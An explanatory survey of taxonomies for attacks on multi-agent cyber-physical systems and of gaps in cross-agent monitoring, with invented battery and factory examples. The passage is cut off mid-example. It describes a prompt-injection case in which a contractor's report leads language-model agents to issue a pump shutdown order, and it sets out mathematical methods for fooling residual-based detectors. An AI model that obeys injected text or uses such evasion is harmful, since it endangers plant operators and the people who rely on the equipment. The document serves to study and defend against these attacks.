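# How attacks on multi-agent systems are classified, and why monitoring across agents is so often found lacking

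## What a multi-agent system is, and what it means to attack or monitor one

A multi-agent system is a set of programs or machines that each sense their surroundings, decide and act, and whose outputs affect one another. Battery controllers on a power grid, robots on a factory floor, or language models that share a job can form one. Engineers use several agents instead of one central computer partly because agents in different places observe different things, and partly because the group can keep working when one agent breaks down. The links between agents that make this possible also give an attacker a way to move from one agent to another.

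### Agents, hosts and equipment

*Security of Multi-Agent Cyber-Physical Systems* (Owoputi and Ray, 2022) uses "agent" for anything that perceives its environment and acts without direct or continuous supervision from a central controller. In this account, an agent chooses its next action based on its sensor readings, whatever its neighbours have sent, its own past actions and its goal. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999), a guide written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that a software agent can exercise the authority of a person or an organization. This matters far more for a program that can order work than for a battery.

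Every agent runs on a host, the device or software platform that executes it. Karnouskos points out in *Industrial Agents Cybersecurity* that an agent has to place some trust in its host, whatever other safeguards exist. Whoever controls the host can read the agent's data, slow the agent down, delete it, or change its stored values so that it reports success based on false information.

Many agents run physical equipment. NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) defines a cyber-physical system as an engineered network of interacting physical and computational components, such as a smart grid or an autonomous vehicle. Operational technology (OT) is the industrial side of such systems and consists of the controllers, networks and software that run machinery, as opposed to office IT. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) describes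 its basic unit, the control loop. A sensor measures a quantity such as pressure or current. A controller compares the measurement with a set point, the value the process should hold, and works out a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, carries out the correction, and the next measurement shows the result. Loops can nest, so that one loop supplies the set point for another. An agent in the outer loop therefore moves equipment indirectly, by changing the inner loop's set point.

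Owoputi and Ray define a multi-agent system as cyber-physical, which excludes teams of language models that only handle text. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 197 works on the security of such teams, defines a multi-agent system by interaction instead. A system counts if it has two or more participants that can each be addressed separately, and if one participant's output can influence another through any of messages, shared data, joint decisions or delegated tasks. The number of models doesn't matter, so three agents running on one language model can form a multi-agent system, but a program that calls several models in sequence inside a single participant does not.

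### Two invented systems

Suppose four controllers, A, B, C and D, each run a battery and must agree on one power set-point, the number of kilowatts that every battery will deliver. They form a ring, and each exchanges values only with its two neighbours. Their opening proposals are 40, 60, 80 and 100 kW. In each round, every controller adds to its own value a quarter of its difference from each neighbour:

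$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{j \in \text{neighbours of } i}(x_j - x_i)$$

After one round the values are 60, 60, 80 and 80. After two they are 65, 65, 75 and 75, and they keep approaching 70, the average of the opening proposals. This is a consensus procedure, in which agents reach a common value by repeatedly adjusting to their neighbours.

Now an attacker takes over D and makes it send 100 in every round, regardless of the values it receives. A, B and C keep following the rule, and their values climb towards 100 too. The four batteries end up delivering close to 400 kW instead of the 280 kW they would have delivered if D had followed the rule. D is a compromised agent, meaning that the attacker controls it while the others still treat it as legitimate. A, B and C outnumber D, but that doesn't help because the rule takes an average, not a majority vote. Stouffer and colleagues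 similarly warn that the supervisory systems that run pipelines and grids have a lot of redundancy against faults, but that it may not be enough against deliberate attacks.

The other system is a factory team of three language-model agents. The first summarizes maintenance reports from technicians and outside contractors. The second, the planner, turns the summaries into a maintenance plan and writes it into a shared schedule. The third reads the schedule and issues work orders, and it alone holds the login for the order system. Contractors have no access to the agents, but they can write reports. If a report contains a command, such as to take a cooling pump out of service, the first agent may pass it on as though it came from someone authorized to give it. This is prompt injection, in which a language model wrongly treats text in its input as an instruction. By the time the command reaches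 the third agent, it looks like any other item in the maintenance plan.

### What agents exchange, and how systems differ

The four channels in Yang and colleagues' definition behave differently under attack. A message affects whoever receives it. The effects of shared data last longer, since deleting the contractor's report doesn't change the schedule that the planner has already filled in. A joint decision, like the 70 kW, belongs to no single controller, so inspecting one controller isn't enough to check it. Delegated authority lets an agent that cannot issue a work order cause one through what it writes. Checking whether that order stayed within its original purpose requires provenance, a record of where the instruction came from and what changed it on the way.

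Systems also differ in who makes decisions. In a system with a leader, one central agent controls the action or settles conflicts, while agents in a leaderless system decide by consensus, as the batteries do. A fifth machine that collected the batteries' proposals and sent back the average would be a leader. It would be a convenient place for an operator to monitor the system, but also a single valuable target for an attacker. But Owoputi and Ray observe that a rogue device can pose as a member when no central controller verifies identities or messages.

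Topology is the pattern of which agents communicate with each other, such as a ring, a chain, a star around one hub, or every agent connected to every other. It determines how far and how fast an attacker's influence travels. In the battery ring, D's false value reaches A and C directly and B a round later. That ring is static, while delivery robots that meet and part have a dynamic topology, in which a compromised robot can pass bad messages to each robot it meets.

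Membership may be closed, as with four named controllers, or open, as it would be if any battery owner could join. Designers often promise that a system works as long as fewer than some fraction of its members are malicious. Yang and colleagues point out that this promise depends on control over who can join, because an attacker in an open system can raise the malicious fraction by adding fake members, for example by registering twenty fake batteries.

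### What counts as an attack

Stouffer and colleagues define an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorized access to a system's services, resources or information, or to compromise its integrity, availability or confidentiality. Owoputi and Ray apply the last three properties to agents and add authentication and authorization.

Confidentiality means only permitted parties can read information, and it fails when a rival energy trader learns how much charge each battery has left. Integrity means nobody has improperly changed or destroyed information, and it fails when someone on the line changes B's 60 to 90 before it reaches C. Availability means authorized agents can get the data and services they need, and it fails when a flood of junk messages stops C from receiving B's values. Authentication means verifying that an agent is what it claims to be, and it fails when a stranger's laptop joins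 the ring under A's name. Authorization means an agent has the right to do what it does, and it fails when C, which is only allowed to propose a power level, rewrites A's safety limit.

The compromised controller D passes most of these tests. Its identity is genuine, it has the right to send proposals, and its messages arrive unaltered. Owoputi and Ray define integrity as an assurance about messages in transit, so D's false numbers count as intact. False data injection is a broader term that covers any change to measurements or messages that makes the receiver act on wrong values, whether the change happens in transit or inside the sender.

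### What a taxonomy is for

A list of threats to the batteries might include eavesdropping, forged messages, flooding and stolen passwords. Such a list doesn't show what is missing, and its entries overlap, since an attacker might use a stolen password to carry out flooding. A taxonomy starts from dimensions, such as the attacker's position and the attack's effect, and places each attack along them. Three positions (outside the ring, inside a controller, on a controller's host) and three effects (reading, altering, blocking) give nine combinations, so an operator whose plans cover four of them can see which five remain. Jansen and Karygiannis sorted threats by the components of an agent system to identify every possible source and target.

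Owoputi and Ray call their taxonomy complete because its categories can describe the external effect of any attack. Coverage in this sense is easy to overrate, because a taxonomy can have a category for every attack even if no one has thought of all the attacks.

A shared taxonomy also helps people compare results. Yang and colleagues complain that closely related studies still use different threat models, units of analysis and metrics. If one lab tests attacks by a compromised agent and another tests attacks by an outsider, their success rates measure different things, and classifying both attacks under the same taxonomy makes that difference clear.

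Where an attack begins also affects the choice of defence. All four batteries drift to 100 kW whether the attacker controls D or rewrites D's messages in transit. Digital signatures, which let a receiver detect altered messages, expose the rewriting but don't help if D itself signs false values. A taxonomy would group these two attacks together if it recorded only the visible effect and not, as Owoputi and Ray also do, where the attack begins.

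### The four steps of monitoring

NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) describes intrusion detection as monitoring the events in a computer system or network and analysing them for signs of possible incidents. Intrusion detection software keeps logs, reports to administrators and, in some versions, tries to stop the incident. Monitoring agents takes four steps, and each can fail even when the others work perfectly.

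The monitor first collects telemetry, which consists of logs, messages and measurements. For the batteries, this might be every value the controllers exchange and each battery's metered output. Later steps can't use data that the monitor didn't collect. Stouffer and colleagues describe a control centre that polls its field devices at set intervals, for example every 5 or 60 seconds, while control loops can cycle in milliseconds. A short manipulation can begin and end between two polls.

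The monitor then compares what it observes with an expectation, which may be a fixed limit, such as no proposal above 120 kW, or a model of the process. If the model predicts that a battery is delivering 70 kW and its meter reads 92 kW, the difference of 22 kW is the residual. Someone has to decide how large a residual deserves attention. A low threshold overwhelms operators with false alarms, while a high one lets an attacker cause larger deviations without being detected.

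A suspicious result must then raise an alarm that somebody notices; an unread log entry is not enough. The detection lag is the time from the start of the attack until the responsible operator discovers it. The last step is the response, such as disconnecting D, falling back to a fixed power level, or holding a work order. Yang and colleagues note that a preventive response must come before the effect becomes irreversible, and that stopping the spread of bad data does not repair what other agents have already stored.

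Monitors differ in how much they observe. NIST distinguishes host-based products, which watch one machine, from network-based ones, which watch traffic, and also describes software that collects logs from many sources and correlates them. (The programs that watch hosts are also called "agents", but in an unrelated sense.) A product can watch all the traffic without monitoring how the agents in a system affect one another. For example, it might check the format of every message in the ring but have no rule about whether D's values respond to its neighbours'. NIST adds that attackers often target the monitor itself, either to stop it from detecting attacks or to read the data it has gathered.

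### Three meanings of "lack of monitoring"

When people say a multi-agent system lacks monitoring, they may mean that nobody has installed any. In the battery ring, for example, the values passed between agents may go unrecorded, or they may be recorded but never compared or used to trigger an alarm. Money and work would fix either problem.

It can also mean that monitoring exists but judges each agent separately. Four programs each watch one controller and report nothing because every value is between 0 and 120 kW. In the first round, A sends D the value 40 and C sends it 80. D starts from 100 and should move to 80, but it stays at 100. Detecting this requires combining A's log, which records the 40, with C's log, which records the 80. The factory team has the same weakness, since the summary, the plan and the work order can each look reasonable to a checker who never traces the order back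 to a contractor's sentence.

It can also mean that the collected data cannot show the attack. Suppose D's honest opening proposal would have been 20 kW, but the attacker changes it to 100 and then lets D follow the rule faithfully. The group settles on 70 instead of 50. An honest group with the same opening proposals would have sent the same messages, so no comparison of messages will find the fraud. Finding it would take different data, such as a reading of D's charge from a meter that the attacker doesn't control.

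This last claim always depends on the observer's position. Yang and colleagues make the general point that a defence can act only on information it can observe. Karnouskos writes that the host platform may not notice one agent attacking another, and that attacks on the underlying network or hardware may be practically undetectable from the agent or its host. Neither statement rules out detection by a better-placed observer. He also writes that scanning an agent's code helps only partly against attacks by several parties working together, because the analysis must also include the pattern of interaction. That remark belongs with the second meaning.

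Each claim needs different evidence. A survey of operators can show that monitoring is absent, and a monitor's design can show that it treats agents one at a time. Establishing that an attack is invisible requires a proof or demonstration that the telemetry looks the same with and without it. A clean incident record isn't enough to establish any of these claims, because a site could have one under any of the three conditions, or because no one attacked it.

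## Classifying attacks by who attacks whom and by visible effect

### Agents, hosts and outsiders

Jansen and Karygiannis wrote their guide for mobile agents, programs that stop running on one host, travel across a network and resume on another. They began with three general kinds of harm: disclosure of information, corruption of information, and denial of service, which keeps legitimate users from a service they need. But they sorted attacks by the relation between attacker and victim. Their model of an agent system has only two components, the agent and its host, so there are few relations. An agent can attack its host, a host can attack an agent, an agent can attack another agent, and an outsider can attack the system.

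An agent can attack its host by masquerading as another agent, using up the host's computing resources, or reading data without permission. The host is vulnerable because it has to run code that its owner did not write and may never have reviewed.

A host can do much more to an agent, because it can read and change the agent's data and watch every instruction the agent executes. If the agent's author has signed the code, the signature exposes later changes to it, but Jansen and Karygiannis knew of no general way to detect malicious changes to the values an agent holds while it runs. If a host alters an agent and the agent then visits several others, it may be impossible to find out which host made the change.

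Agents can attack each other by masquerading, flooding each other with messages, or tampering with each other's code or data. An agent can also take part in a transaction and later deny it, which is called repudiation. A host can't prevent a false denial, but it can keep records to settle the dispute. Outsiders, including remote users, remote agents and other hosts, can attack the host's operating system by conventional means, or copy a message in transit and resend it. For example, someone who intercepts an agent's purchase order can replay it several times, so that the agent buys more than its owner intended.

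The agent-against-agent class covers only agents on the same host. Jansen and Karygiannis count an attack on an agent elsewhere as an attack by an outsider, because it mainly exploits the hosts' communications. If each of the four battery controllers runs on its own host, any attack by D on A or C counts as an outsider's, even though D is a member of the ring. If an engineer moved all four controllers onto one server, sending the same false values would count as an agent-against-agent attack.

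NIST withdrew the guide by Jansen and Karygiannis in August 2018 because it considered current technology "significantly more complex" than the environment the guide describes. By then, Karnouskos had adapted the guide's classes to industry.

### The industrial version

Karnouskos keeps the three relations between agents and hosts but replaces the class for outsiders with one for attacks through the underlying infrastructure (networks, operating systems and hardware). He also adds "complex" attacks, which usually involve several cooperating parties and may begin only when a particular event occurs. The table gives an invented industrial example for each class.

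| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Host against agent | The computer that runs battery controller B gives B a false charge reading, so B offers power that its battery doesn't have. |
| Agent against host | A scheduling agent rewrites the network rules on a shared factory computer and cuts off every other agent running there. |
| Agent against agent | The agent for a milling machine accepts a job in a negotiation and later denies it, so nobody makes the part. |
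| Infrastructure against agent or host | An attacker replaces a battery's firmware (its built-in software), and the controller above it receives false readings. |
| Complex attack | Two warehouse robots both report a clear aisle when it is blocked, but only when one particular vehicle approaches. |

Karnouskos cites published work on infrastructure attacks that use malicious USB devices, network cards and battery firmware. These attacks threaten any software on the affected machine, whether or not it is an agent. He has less evidence for the other classes. In 2015 he found that industry made only limited use of agents in production, although several had worked in laboratories, so for these classes he mostly describes what an attacker could do.

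Some of these possibilities are easy to overlook. For instance, an agent can behave suspiciously enough to trigger its host's security measures, which interrupt services for legitimate users even though the host isn't overloaded.

The main real case Karnouskos discusses is Stuxnet, a computer worm that reached the control systems of a nuclear facility. He writes that a trustworthy employee with an infected laptop or USB drive, such as a contractor doing maintenance, would have been enough to spread it. The worm fits his infrastructure class reasonably well, but none of his five classes has a place for human users such as the contractor, although he argues elsewhere in the same work that security has to include them.

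The class of complex attacks has a different problem because it isn't defined by a relation between an attacker and a victim. If two agents cooperate to disable their host, the attack belongs to both the complex class and the agent-against-host class. An operator who counts incidents by class would have to count it twice or choose one class arbitrarily. The complex class is still useful because it records coordination and timing, which the NIST scheme leaves out.

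### Matching attacks with defences

Bijani and Robertson (2012), in *A review of attacks and security approaches in open multi-agent systems*, classified attacks on open systems to recommend defences against each class. Bijani (2013), in *Securing Open Multi-agent Systems Governed by Electronic Institutions*, gives the scheme in detail. Agents in these systems cooperate by following interaction models, written protocols that define roles and specify who sends what to whom. Any agent can write and publish one for others to use.

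The scheme has three levels. The top level is the security property that the attack violates:

- Disclosure attacks violate confidentiality.
- Modification attacks violate integrity.
- Denial-of-service attacks violate availability.
- Fake-identity attacks violate accountability, the ability to hold an agent responsible for what it does.

Below that, Bijani separates traditional techniques from modern ones, then records whether the attack targets the sender, the recipient or the information passing between them. He doesn't intend the classes to be mutually exclusive.

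Some of the modern techniques exploit the protocol. In one of Bijani's examples, a researcher asks a laboratory's agent about two proteins, X and Y. Neither name is secret, but the laboratory wants to keep secret whether the two combine. The researcher has written the interaction model so that the laboratory replies only if they do, so receiving a reply reveals the secret even though the reply contains nothing confidential. Another example is an interaction model that makes every agent receiving a list of peers forward the list to every peer on it. Each recipient then does the same, and the messages flood the system.

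Bijani rates ten defensive techniques against 17 attacks. Five of the techniques are for prevention, such as encryption and access control, and five are for detection, such as traffic monitoring. Each rating shows whether the technique is effective and feasible, makes the attack harder without solving the problem, or does not work at all. Bijani suggests limiting the number and scope of queries to counter an attacker who reconstructs a confidential body of knowledge by asking many small, permitted questions. For flooding, he suggests measuring the average traffic between agents and reacting when an agent's traffic departs from that average.

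This is more practical than a bare list of threats, but the ratings are probably optimistic. They apply only if the operator uses the most effective version of each technique, and Bijani calls them imprecise because results vary with a system's design and purpose. He also assumes that attackers don't control the machines on which agents run, which excludes the host, potentially the most powerful attacker in the NIST scheme. That assumption may suit a study of how agents attack one another, but it may not hold for an operator whose controllers sit in unlocked cabinets.

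Bijani's risk scores need similar care. He rates each attack from 1 to 3 on damage, ease of repetition, ease of exploitation, share of agents affected and ease of discovery, then averages the five numbers. Interception and the flooding of communication links score highest, at 2.6. The injection of false messages scores lowest, at 1.2, with the minimum rating for damage. These scores are judgements about a generic system, based on published attacks and his own experience, and Bijani says each system needs its own weights. In the battery ring, for example, one controller's false messages can raise total output by up to 120 kW, so an operator who used the generic scores would rank a serious attack last.

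### Five dimensions of visible effect

Owoputi and Ray describe each attack along five dimensions, so a single attack gets five labels instead of one.

| Dimension | What it records | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Effect on communication | Disclosure, mutation, denial of service, impersonation |
| Origin | Point at which the attacker gets in | Compromised agent, man in the middle, malicious or compromised host |
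| Target | Victim | One agent, the whole fleet, the host, the middleware that controls the system |
| Frequency | Timing | Continuous for a limited time, at intervals, triggered by an event |
| Impact | Consequence | Worse performance, leaked information, changed data or configuration |

Mutation covers two kinds of tampering. In an altering attack, the attacker changes something that already exists, such as a message, an agent's code or the system's event log. In one version, two or more malicious agents surround a sender and jointly change the messages it sends. In an injection attack, the attacker adds something new, either by sending malicious messages or planting false information in an agent's stored knowledge. Denial of service includes flooding and logical attacks, such as trapping agents in an endless loop of useless tasks.

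The origin dimension classifies attacks by whether the attacker works from inside an agent or between agents. Mustafa and Modares, cited by Owoputi and Ray, showed mathematically that a compromised agent can harm intact agents reachable from it through communication links. A man in the middle intercepts messages between two parties and can rewrite them. In experiments on robots moving in formation, such attacks readily disrupted the formation, and some caused irreparable loss.

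The frequency dimension includes event-triggered attacks, or logic bombs, which start only at a certain time, at a certain location or when a particular agent arrives. Impact can also vary in degree. An attack may only lengthen the time agents need to reach consensus, but in some systems that delay can cause complete failure.

Owoputi and Ray call this classification "black-box" because it ignores how an attack works and describes it only by features available to an external observer. Neither that label nor their claim that the classification is complete is entirely accurate.

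If someone secretly copies the messages in the battery ring, the batteries still deliver the same power and exchange the same values. This copying is disclosure, one of the four operations, but an external observer sees no effect until the stolen information turns up somewhere.

The origin dimension is harder to assign. A and C cannot tell whether D is compromised or a man in the middle is rewriting D's unsigned messages. An investigator has to examine D or the connection to find out, but a black-box description is supposed to work without such inside information. Yet an operator needs to know the origin to choose a defence.

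The claim of completeness holds up better, but mainly because the categories are broad. If an attacker points a heat lamp at the temperature sensor on battery B, the controller may lower its proposed power to protect the battery. Nobody has entered an agent or a host or intercepted a message, so none of the listed origins fits. "Worse performance" still describes the effect, and Owoputi and Ray claim completeness only for external effects, not causes. But the same label would fit a worn-out battery. A replayed message is also hard to classify. Jansen and Karygiannis list replay as a separate threat, while here it probably counts as injection, even though every copy is a genuine message.

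### Repudiation and deception in the wrong place

Owoputi and Ray's four operations closely match the four top-level classes in Bijani's *Security in Open Multi-agent Systems* (2011), published more than a decade earlier, which they cite. They call modification "mutation" and fake identity "impersonation", and they divide impersonation into deception and repudiation, as Bijani divided fake identity.

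This division makes some sense in Bijani's scheme, where fake identity is the class for violations of accountability, because an agent that denies its actions avoids accountability just as one with a false name does. But Owoputi and Ray define an operation by its effect on communication, and they describe impersonation as the creation of many anonymous agents. Repudiation doesn't require anonymous agents, since the milling machine's agent can use its own name both to accept a job and to deny having accepted it.

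Their account of repudiation also combines two acts. The attacker creates fake agents that vouch for a malicious agent and raise its trust score, and the malicious agent then does business with others and denies having done so. Bijani classifies the vouching as deception, because it attacks the reputation system, and uses "repudiation" only for the denial. The two acts need different remedies because controls on who can join make it harder to create fake agents, while reliable records help to settle a denial.

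The placement of deception is probably a more serious problem. Owoputi and Ray give the example of an attack that injects false signals into measurement data as it crosses a network. This attack requires no impersonation, and their mutation category already covers false information, so an analyst could defend either label.

An operator who classifies D's false power values as impersonation would naturally strengthen identity checks, which D would pass because it is using its own identity. The ambiguity also makes attack statistics unreliable, because two analysts who agree on the facts of the same hundred incidents could report very different numbers of mutation and impersonation attacks.

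The older scheme has a similar oddity. Jansen and Karygiannis put agents that spread false information under denial of service, reasoning that false information keeps other agents from finishing their tasks correctly or on time. A reader looking for corrupted data under its own heading could easily miss this.

### One attack under four schemes

Suppose a contractor connects an infected laptop to the host of battery controller D during maintenance. The malware changes D's program so that D sends 100 kW from 5 to 8 p.m. every day, regardless of the values it receives. For the rest of the day, D follows the consensus rule.

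If each battery holds 210 kWh at 5 p.m., it can deliver the honest value of 70 kW for three hours. Because of D, all four batteries instead deliver close to 100 kW and run empty after a little over two hours, while demand is still high.

| Scheme | Classification | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Jansen and Karygiannis | Outsider against the system, because D and its victims run on different hosts | D's membership in the ring and the daily timing |
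| Karnouskos | Agent against agent, and arguably also a complex attack, because the time of day triggers it | The contractor and the laptop |
| Bijani | Modification, by injecting false messages | The timing, D's position in the ring and the infected host |
| Owoputi and Ray | Mutation by injection, from a compromised agent, against the whole fleet, at intervals, with worse performance | How the attacker reached D |

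None of the entries in Jansen and Karygiannis's list fully fits D. They list masquerading, unauthorized access, denial of service and replay as attacks by outsiders. D is a genuine member that sends new messages at the normal rate, so it does none of these. Jansen and Karygiannis acknowledge in a separate discussion of accountability that an authenticated agent can lie, but they don't list lying as a threat of its own.

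Karnouskos has a closer category, "masquerading and misinformation", although D only spreads misinformation. Whether the attack also counts as complex depends on whether that requires several parties to cooperate or only a time trigger.

Owoputi and Ray record the most, and only their entry gives both D's role and the timing. But the frequency label is ambiguous, because they count time as an event that can trigger an attack. A daily attack at 5 p.m. could therefore be both event-triggered and at intervals. If D's program reacts to high demand instead of the clock, the attack may also begin on an unusually cold morning, which an operator who has labelled it "at intervals" won't expect. A week of ordinary evenings wouldn't show which trigger the program uses.

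All four entries describe the end of the attack but omit the sequence that led to it. The relational schemes can recover much of that sequence if an analyst classifies each step separately. The laptop attacks D's host, which is an outsider's attack on the system. The host then changes D's program, which is a host attacking an agent. Finally, D misleads A and C. Separating the steps reveals at least three opportunities to stop the attack: checking laptops before they connect, verifying the signature on D's code, and comparing D's values with those of its neighbours. An operator who records only the false values will probably think only of comparing values.

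The five dimensions suit such a sequence less well because they have only one field for origin. "Compromised agent" is the correct origin for the false values, but the entry would be the same if the attacker had stolen a password or replaced the firmware. An analyst could fill in all five dimensions for each step, although Owoputi and Ray present them as a description of one attack.

No scheme has a field for who could have seen the attack, and readers can't work this out from the labels. B exchanges values only with A and C, which both follow the rule, so B has no evidence against D. A and C would have to combine their logs to show that D broke the rule. An inspection of the ring at noon would find no fault. The owner of D's host could discover the changed program, unless the malware hides it. The grid operator can see from the meters that the batteries are delivering almost 400 kW, but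 can't know without the opening proposals that the total should have been 280 kW.

An operator could add two columns to any of the four schemes, one for the steps that led to the attack and one for who could notice each step. For D's false values, the second column would list anyone who holds the logs of both A and C during peak hours, but not B.

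## Classifying attacks on sensor and control signals

The four schemes compared so far record how an attacker gets in and what harm follows. They leave out how much the attacker has to know, which often determines whether anyone notices the attack. Suppose an attacker makes battery A deliver 90 kW instead of 70. If A's meter reads 90, an alarm should sound quickly. If the attacker can also change the meter's reading, and knows it should be 70, there may be no alarm. Control engineers have equations for the equipment they run, so they can calculate which outcome to expect.

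### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

*A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (Teixeira, Shames and colleagues, 2012) studies a controller connected to a physical process through a network. A detector beside the controller receives the sensors' measurements and the controller's commands, and raises an alarm when the residual gets too large.

One classification describes an attacker by three resources. The first is prior knowledge of the process, the controller and the detector. The second is which signals the attacker can read during the attack. The third is which signals the attacker can change or block, together with any physical access, such as a valve within reach. Each resource is an axis, so an attack is a point in a three-dimensional space.

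| Attack | Prior knowledge | Signals read | Signals changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eavesdropping | None | Some | None |
| Denial of service | None | None | Blocks sensor or actuator data |
| Replay | None for the recording itself | The channels to be replayed | The same channels, often with physical tampering |
| Bias injection | How a constant error affects the process and the residual in the long run | None | Some sensors and actuators |
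| Zero-dynamics | An exact model of the process | None | Actuator commands |
| Covert | Everything | Sensors and actuators | All sensors and actuators |

A denial-of-service attack takes little to carry out and is easy to detect, since the data stop arriving. But Teixeira and colleagues point out that an operator may blame the missing data on a bad network connection.

In a replay attack, the attacker records a sensor's readings during normal operation and later sends the recording in place of the live readings, usually to hide some physical tampering. The harm comes from hiding the live readings, not from repetition as with a replayed purchase order. The attacker doesn't need to understand the process to copy its readings. But an attacker who controls only some of the sensors must keep the tampering from affecting the others, which takes some knowledge of how the parts of the process are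 connected.

The covert attack requires the most access and knowledge, because the attacker must alter both commands and readings and predict how the system will respond. The attacker orders battery A to deliver an extra 20 kW, calculates that this will raise the meter reading by 20 kW, and subtracts 20 kW from the reading before it reaches the controller. The controller then receives the expected 70 kW and does not react. If the attacker's model is slightly wrong and predicts a rise of 18 kW, the controller receives 72 kW, which leaves a residual (the difference between the received and expected readings) of 2 kW.

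Replay, bias injection, zero-dynamics and covert attacks are all forms of false data injection in the broad sense. Papers on control often use the term more narrowly, for attacks close to bias injection, in which the attacker adds a chosen error to the data.

The scheme adds to Karnouskos's account of Stuxnet, which concentrated on how the worm got in. Teixeira and colleagues note that Stuxnet could both record and manipulate data in the control network, and they infer from its complexity that its developers also knew a good deal about the physical plant. That puts it fairly high on all three axes, and few attackers could match it. But the axes describe what an attacker needs, not how much harm the attack does. In experiments by Teixeira and colleagues, an attack that needed only partial knowledge stayed hidden throughout, while one that needed a perfect model eventually set off the alarm.

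### The residual test

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed the residual test that control centres use to find bad meter readings. A control centre estimates the state of the grid, $x$, from the readings of its meters, $z$. In the simplified linear model that they study, the two are related by

$$z = Hx + e$$

The matrix $H$ gives the reading each meter should have for any state, and depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. $e$ is ordinary meter error. If an attacker adds $a$ to the readings and $e$ is small enough to ignore, the readings become $z = Hx + a$.

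Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the output of one battery, and each reads 100 kW. The state is a single number and $H$ is a column of three ones, so the best estimate is the average of the readings. If an attacker raises one meter to 115, the estimate moves to 105 and the residuals are −5, −5 and +10. The control centre takes the square root of the sum of their squares, about 12.2, which sets off an alarm if the threshold is 5. If the attacker instead raises all three meters to 115, the estimate becomes 115 and every residual is zero. The readings pass the test with a lower value than genuine, slightly noisy readings would produce.

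Liu and colleagues proved the general condition. An attack passes whenever

$$a = Hc$$

for some vector $c$, meaning that the false readings are exactly the ones that a different state would have produced. The estimate $\hat{x}$ then moves by $c$, and the residual stays as it was:

$$(z + a) - H(\hat{x} + c) = (z - H\hat{x}) + (a - Hc) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The attacker can choose $c$ freely, so the error in the estimate can be as large as the attacker likes.

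Three meters on one quantity make this look harder than it is, because any false value of $x$ changes all three readings. Suppose instead that one meter measures battery A, another measures battery B, and a third measures their total. The honest readings are 70, 70 and 140. To make A appear to deliver 15 kW more, the attacker changes two meters:

$$a = Hc = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}15\\ 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}15\\ 0\\ 15\end{pmatrix}$$

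The control centre receives 85, 70 and 155, which add up. An attacker who controls only the meters on A and B can add 15 to one, subtract 15 from the other and leave the total unchanged. Liu and colleagues showed that with $m$ meters and $n$ state variables, control of any $m - n + 1$ meters is enough for such an attack, which in this example means any two.

In a large grid, the attacker often needs far fewer meters, because each state variable affects only a small number of them. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on the IEEE 300-bus system, a standard test grid with 1,122 meters. To change one chosen variable by a chosen amount, the attacker needed to compromise only 10 meters in most cases. To introduce an error of any kind, the attacker needed only four, and an ordinary PC found a suitable set in about 110 milliseconds.

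These numbers are for an attacker who knows $H$ and can write to the meters. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy. A grid's configuration changes often because of maintenance and outages, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many meters are in guarded substations. The linear model is also less accurate for large grids, so readings that fit it perfectly may not fit the real grid as well. An experienced operator may also notice that something is wrong even when the test finds nothing. The proof shows that the test can miss attacks, but it is not evidence that attackers are exploiting this.

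An attacker who can't satisfy $a = Hc$ can still distort the estimate by keeping the residual below the alarm threshold. With three meters on one battery and a threshold of 5, raising a single meter by 6 kW produces a combined residual of about 4.9, so the estimate is off by 2 kW and no alarm is triggered. Liu and colleagues call this a generalized false data injection attack. It leaves a trace in the data, but one small enough that the operator chose to tolerate it when setting the threshold.

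### Detecting an attack and finding its source

Adding a fourth meter that the attacker cannot change exposes the attack on the first three. The readings are now 115, 115, 115 and 100, and the estimate is 111.25. The residuals are +3.75 for each false reading and −11.25 for the correct one, which is enough to set off the alarm. Liu and colleagues describe an older practice of removing the reading with the largest residual (after some scaling) and running the test again. Here that would remove the only correct reading and leave three false readings that agree perfectly.

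*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) treats detecting an attack and identifying the corrupted components as separate problems, and proves how they are related. Some attack on $k$ components is impossible to identify if and only if some attack on at most $2k$ components is impossible to detect. For example, if four meters on the same battery all report the same false value, the control centre cannot detect the attack. It therefore cannot always identify two false meters among the four, because two readings of 115 and two of 100 could mean that either pair is false. With five meters, it can identify two false ones.

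Protecting a few existing meters can work as well as buying new ones. In the example with A, B and their total, suppose the attacker cannot change the readings on A's meter or the total's meter. Faking A's value would require changing the reading on A's meter, and faking only B's value would require changing the total. Protecting both meters therefore rules out every attack of the form $a = Hc$, while protecting just one rules out only some. Liu and colleagues cite Bobba and others, who calculated how many meters a grid operator has to protect.

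### Attacks that unfold over time

The residual test checks each set of readings separately. Pasqualetti and colleagues call this a static monitor and show that it cannot detect any attack that changes only the process. If the attacker actually makes a battery deliver 90 kW, three untampered meters will all give the same reading of 90 kW.

A dynamic monitor also uses a model of how readings should follow from earlier ones. A battery delivering 70 kW should lose 35 kWh in half an hour, so if it loses 45, something is wrong. To pass this test, the attacker's changes have to fit the behaviour of the process at every moment.

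Some attacks still do. Pasqualetti and colleagues call an attack undetectable if the system, operating normally from some starting state, could have produced the same measurements. They write the process as a set of linear equations, $E\dot{x} = Ax + Bu$ for the state and $y = Cx + Du$ for the measurements, where $u$ is the attacker's signal. They proved that an undetectable attack exists exactly when there is a number $s$, a vector $g$ and a nonzero state $x$ such that

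$$(sE - A)x = Bg \quad\text{and}\quad Cx + Dg = 0$$

The left-hand equation describes an input that drives the state along a path. The right-hand equation requires their combined effect on the measurements to be zero at all times. Engineers call this hidden motion the system's zero dynamics.

A small invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that raising a pump command by some amount raises a sensor's reading by the same amount at once, but lowers it by twice as much one step later. If the attacker adds $a_k$ to the command at step $k$, the reading changes by

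$$a_k - 2a_{k-1}$$

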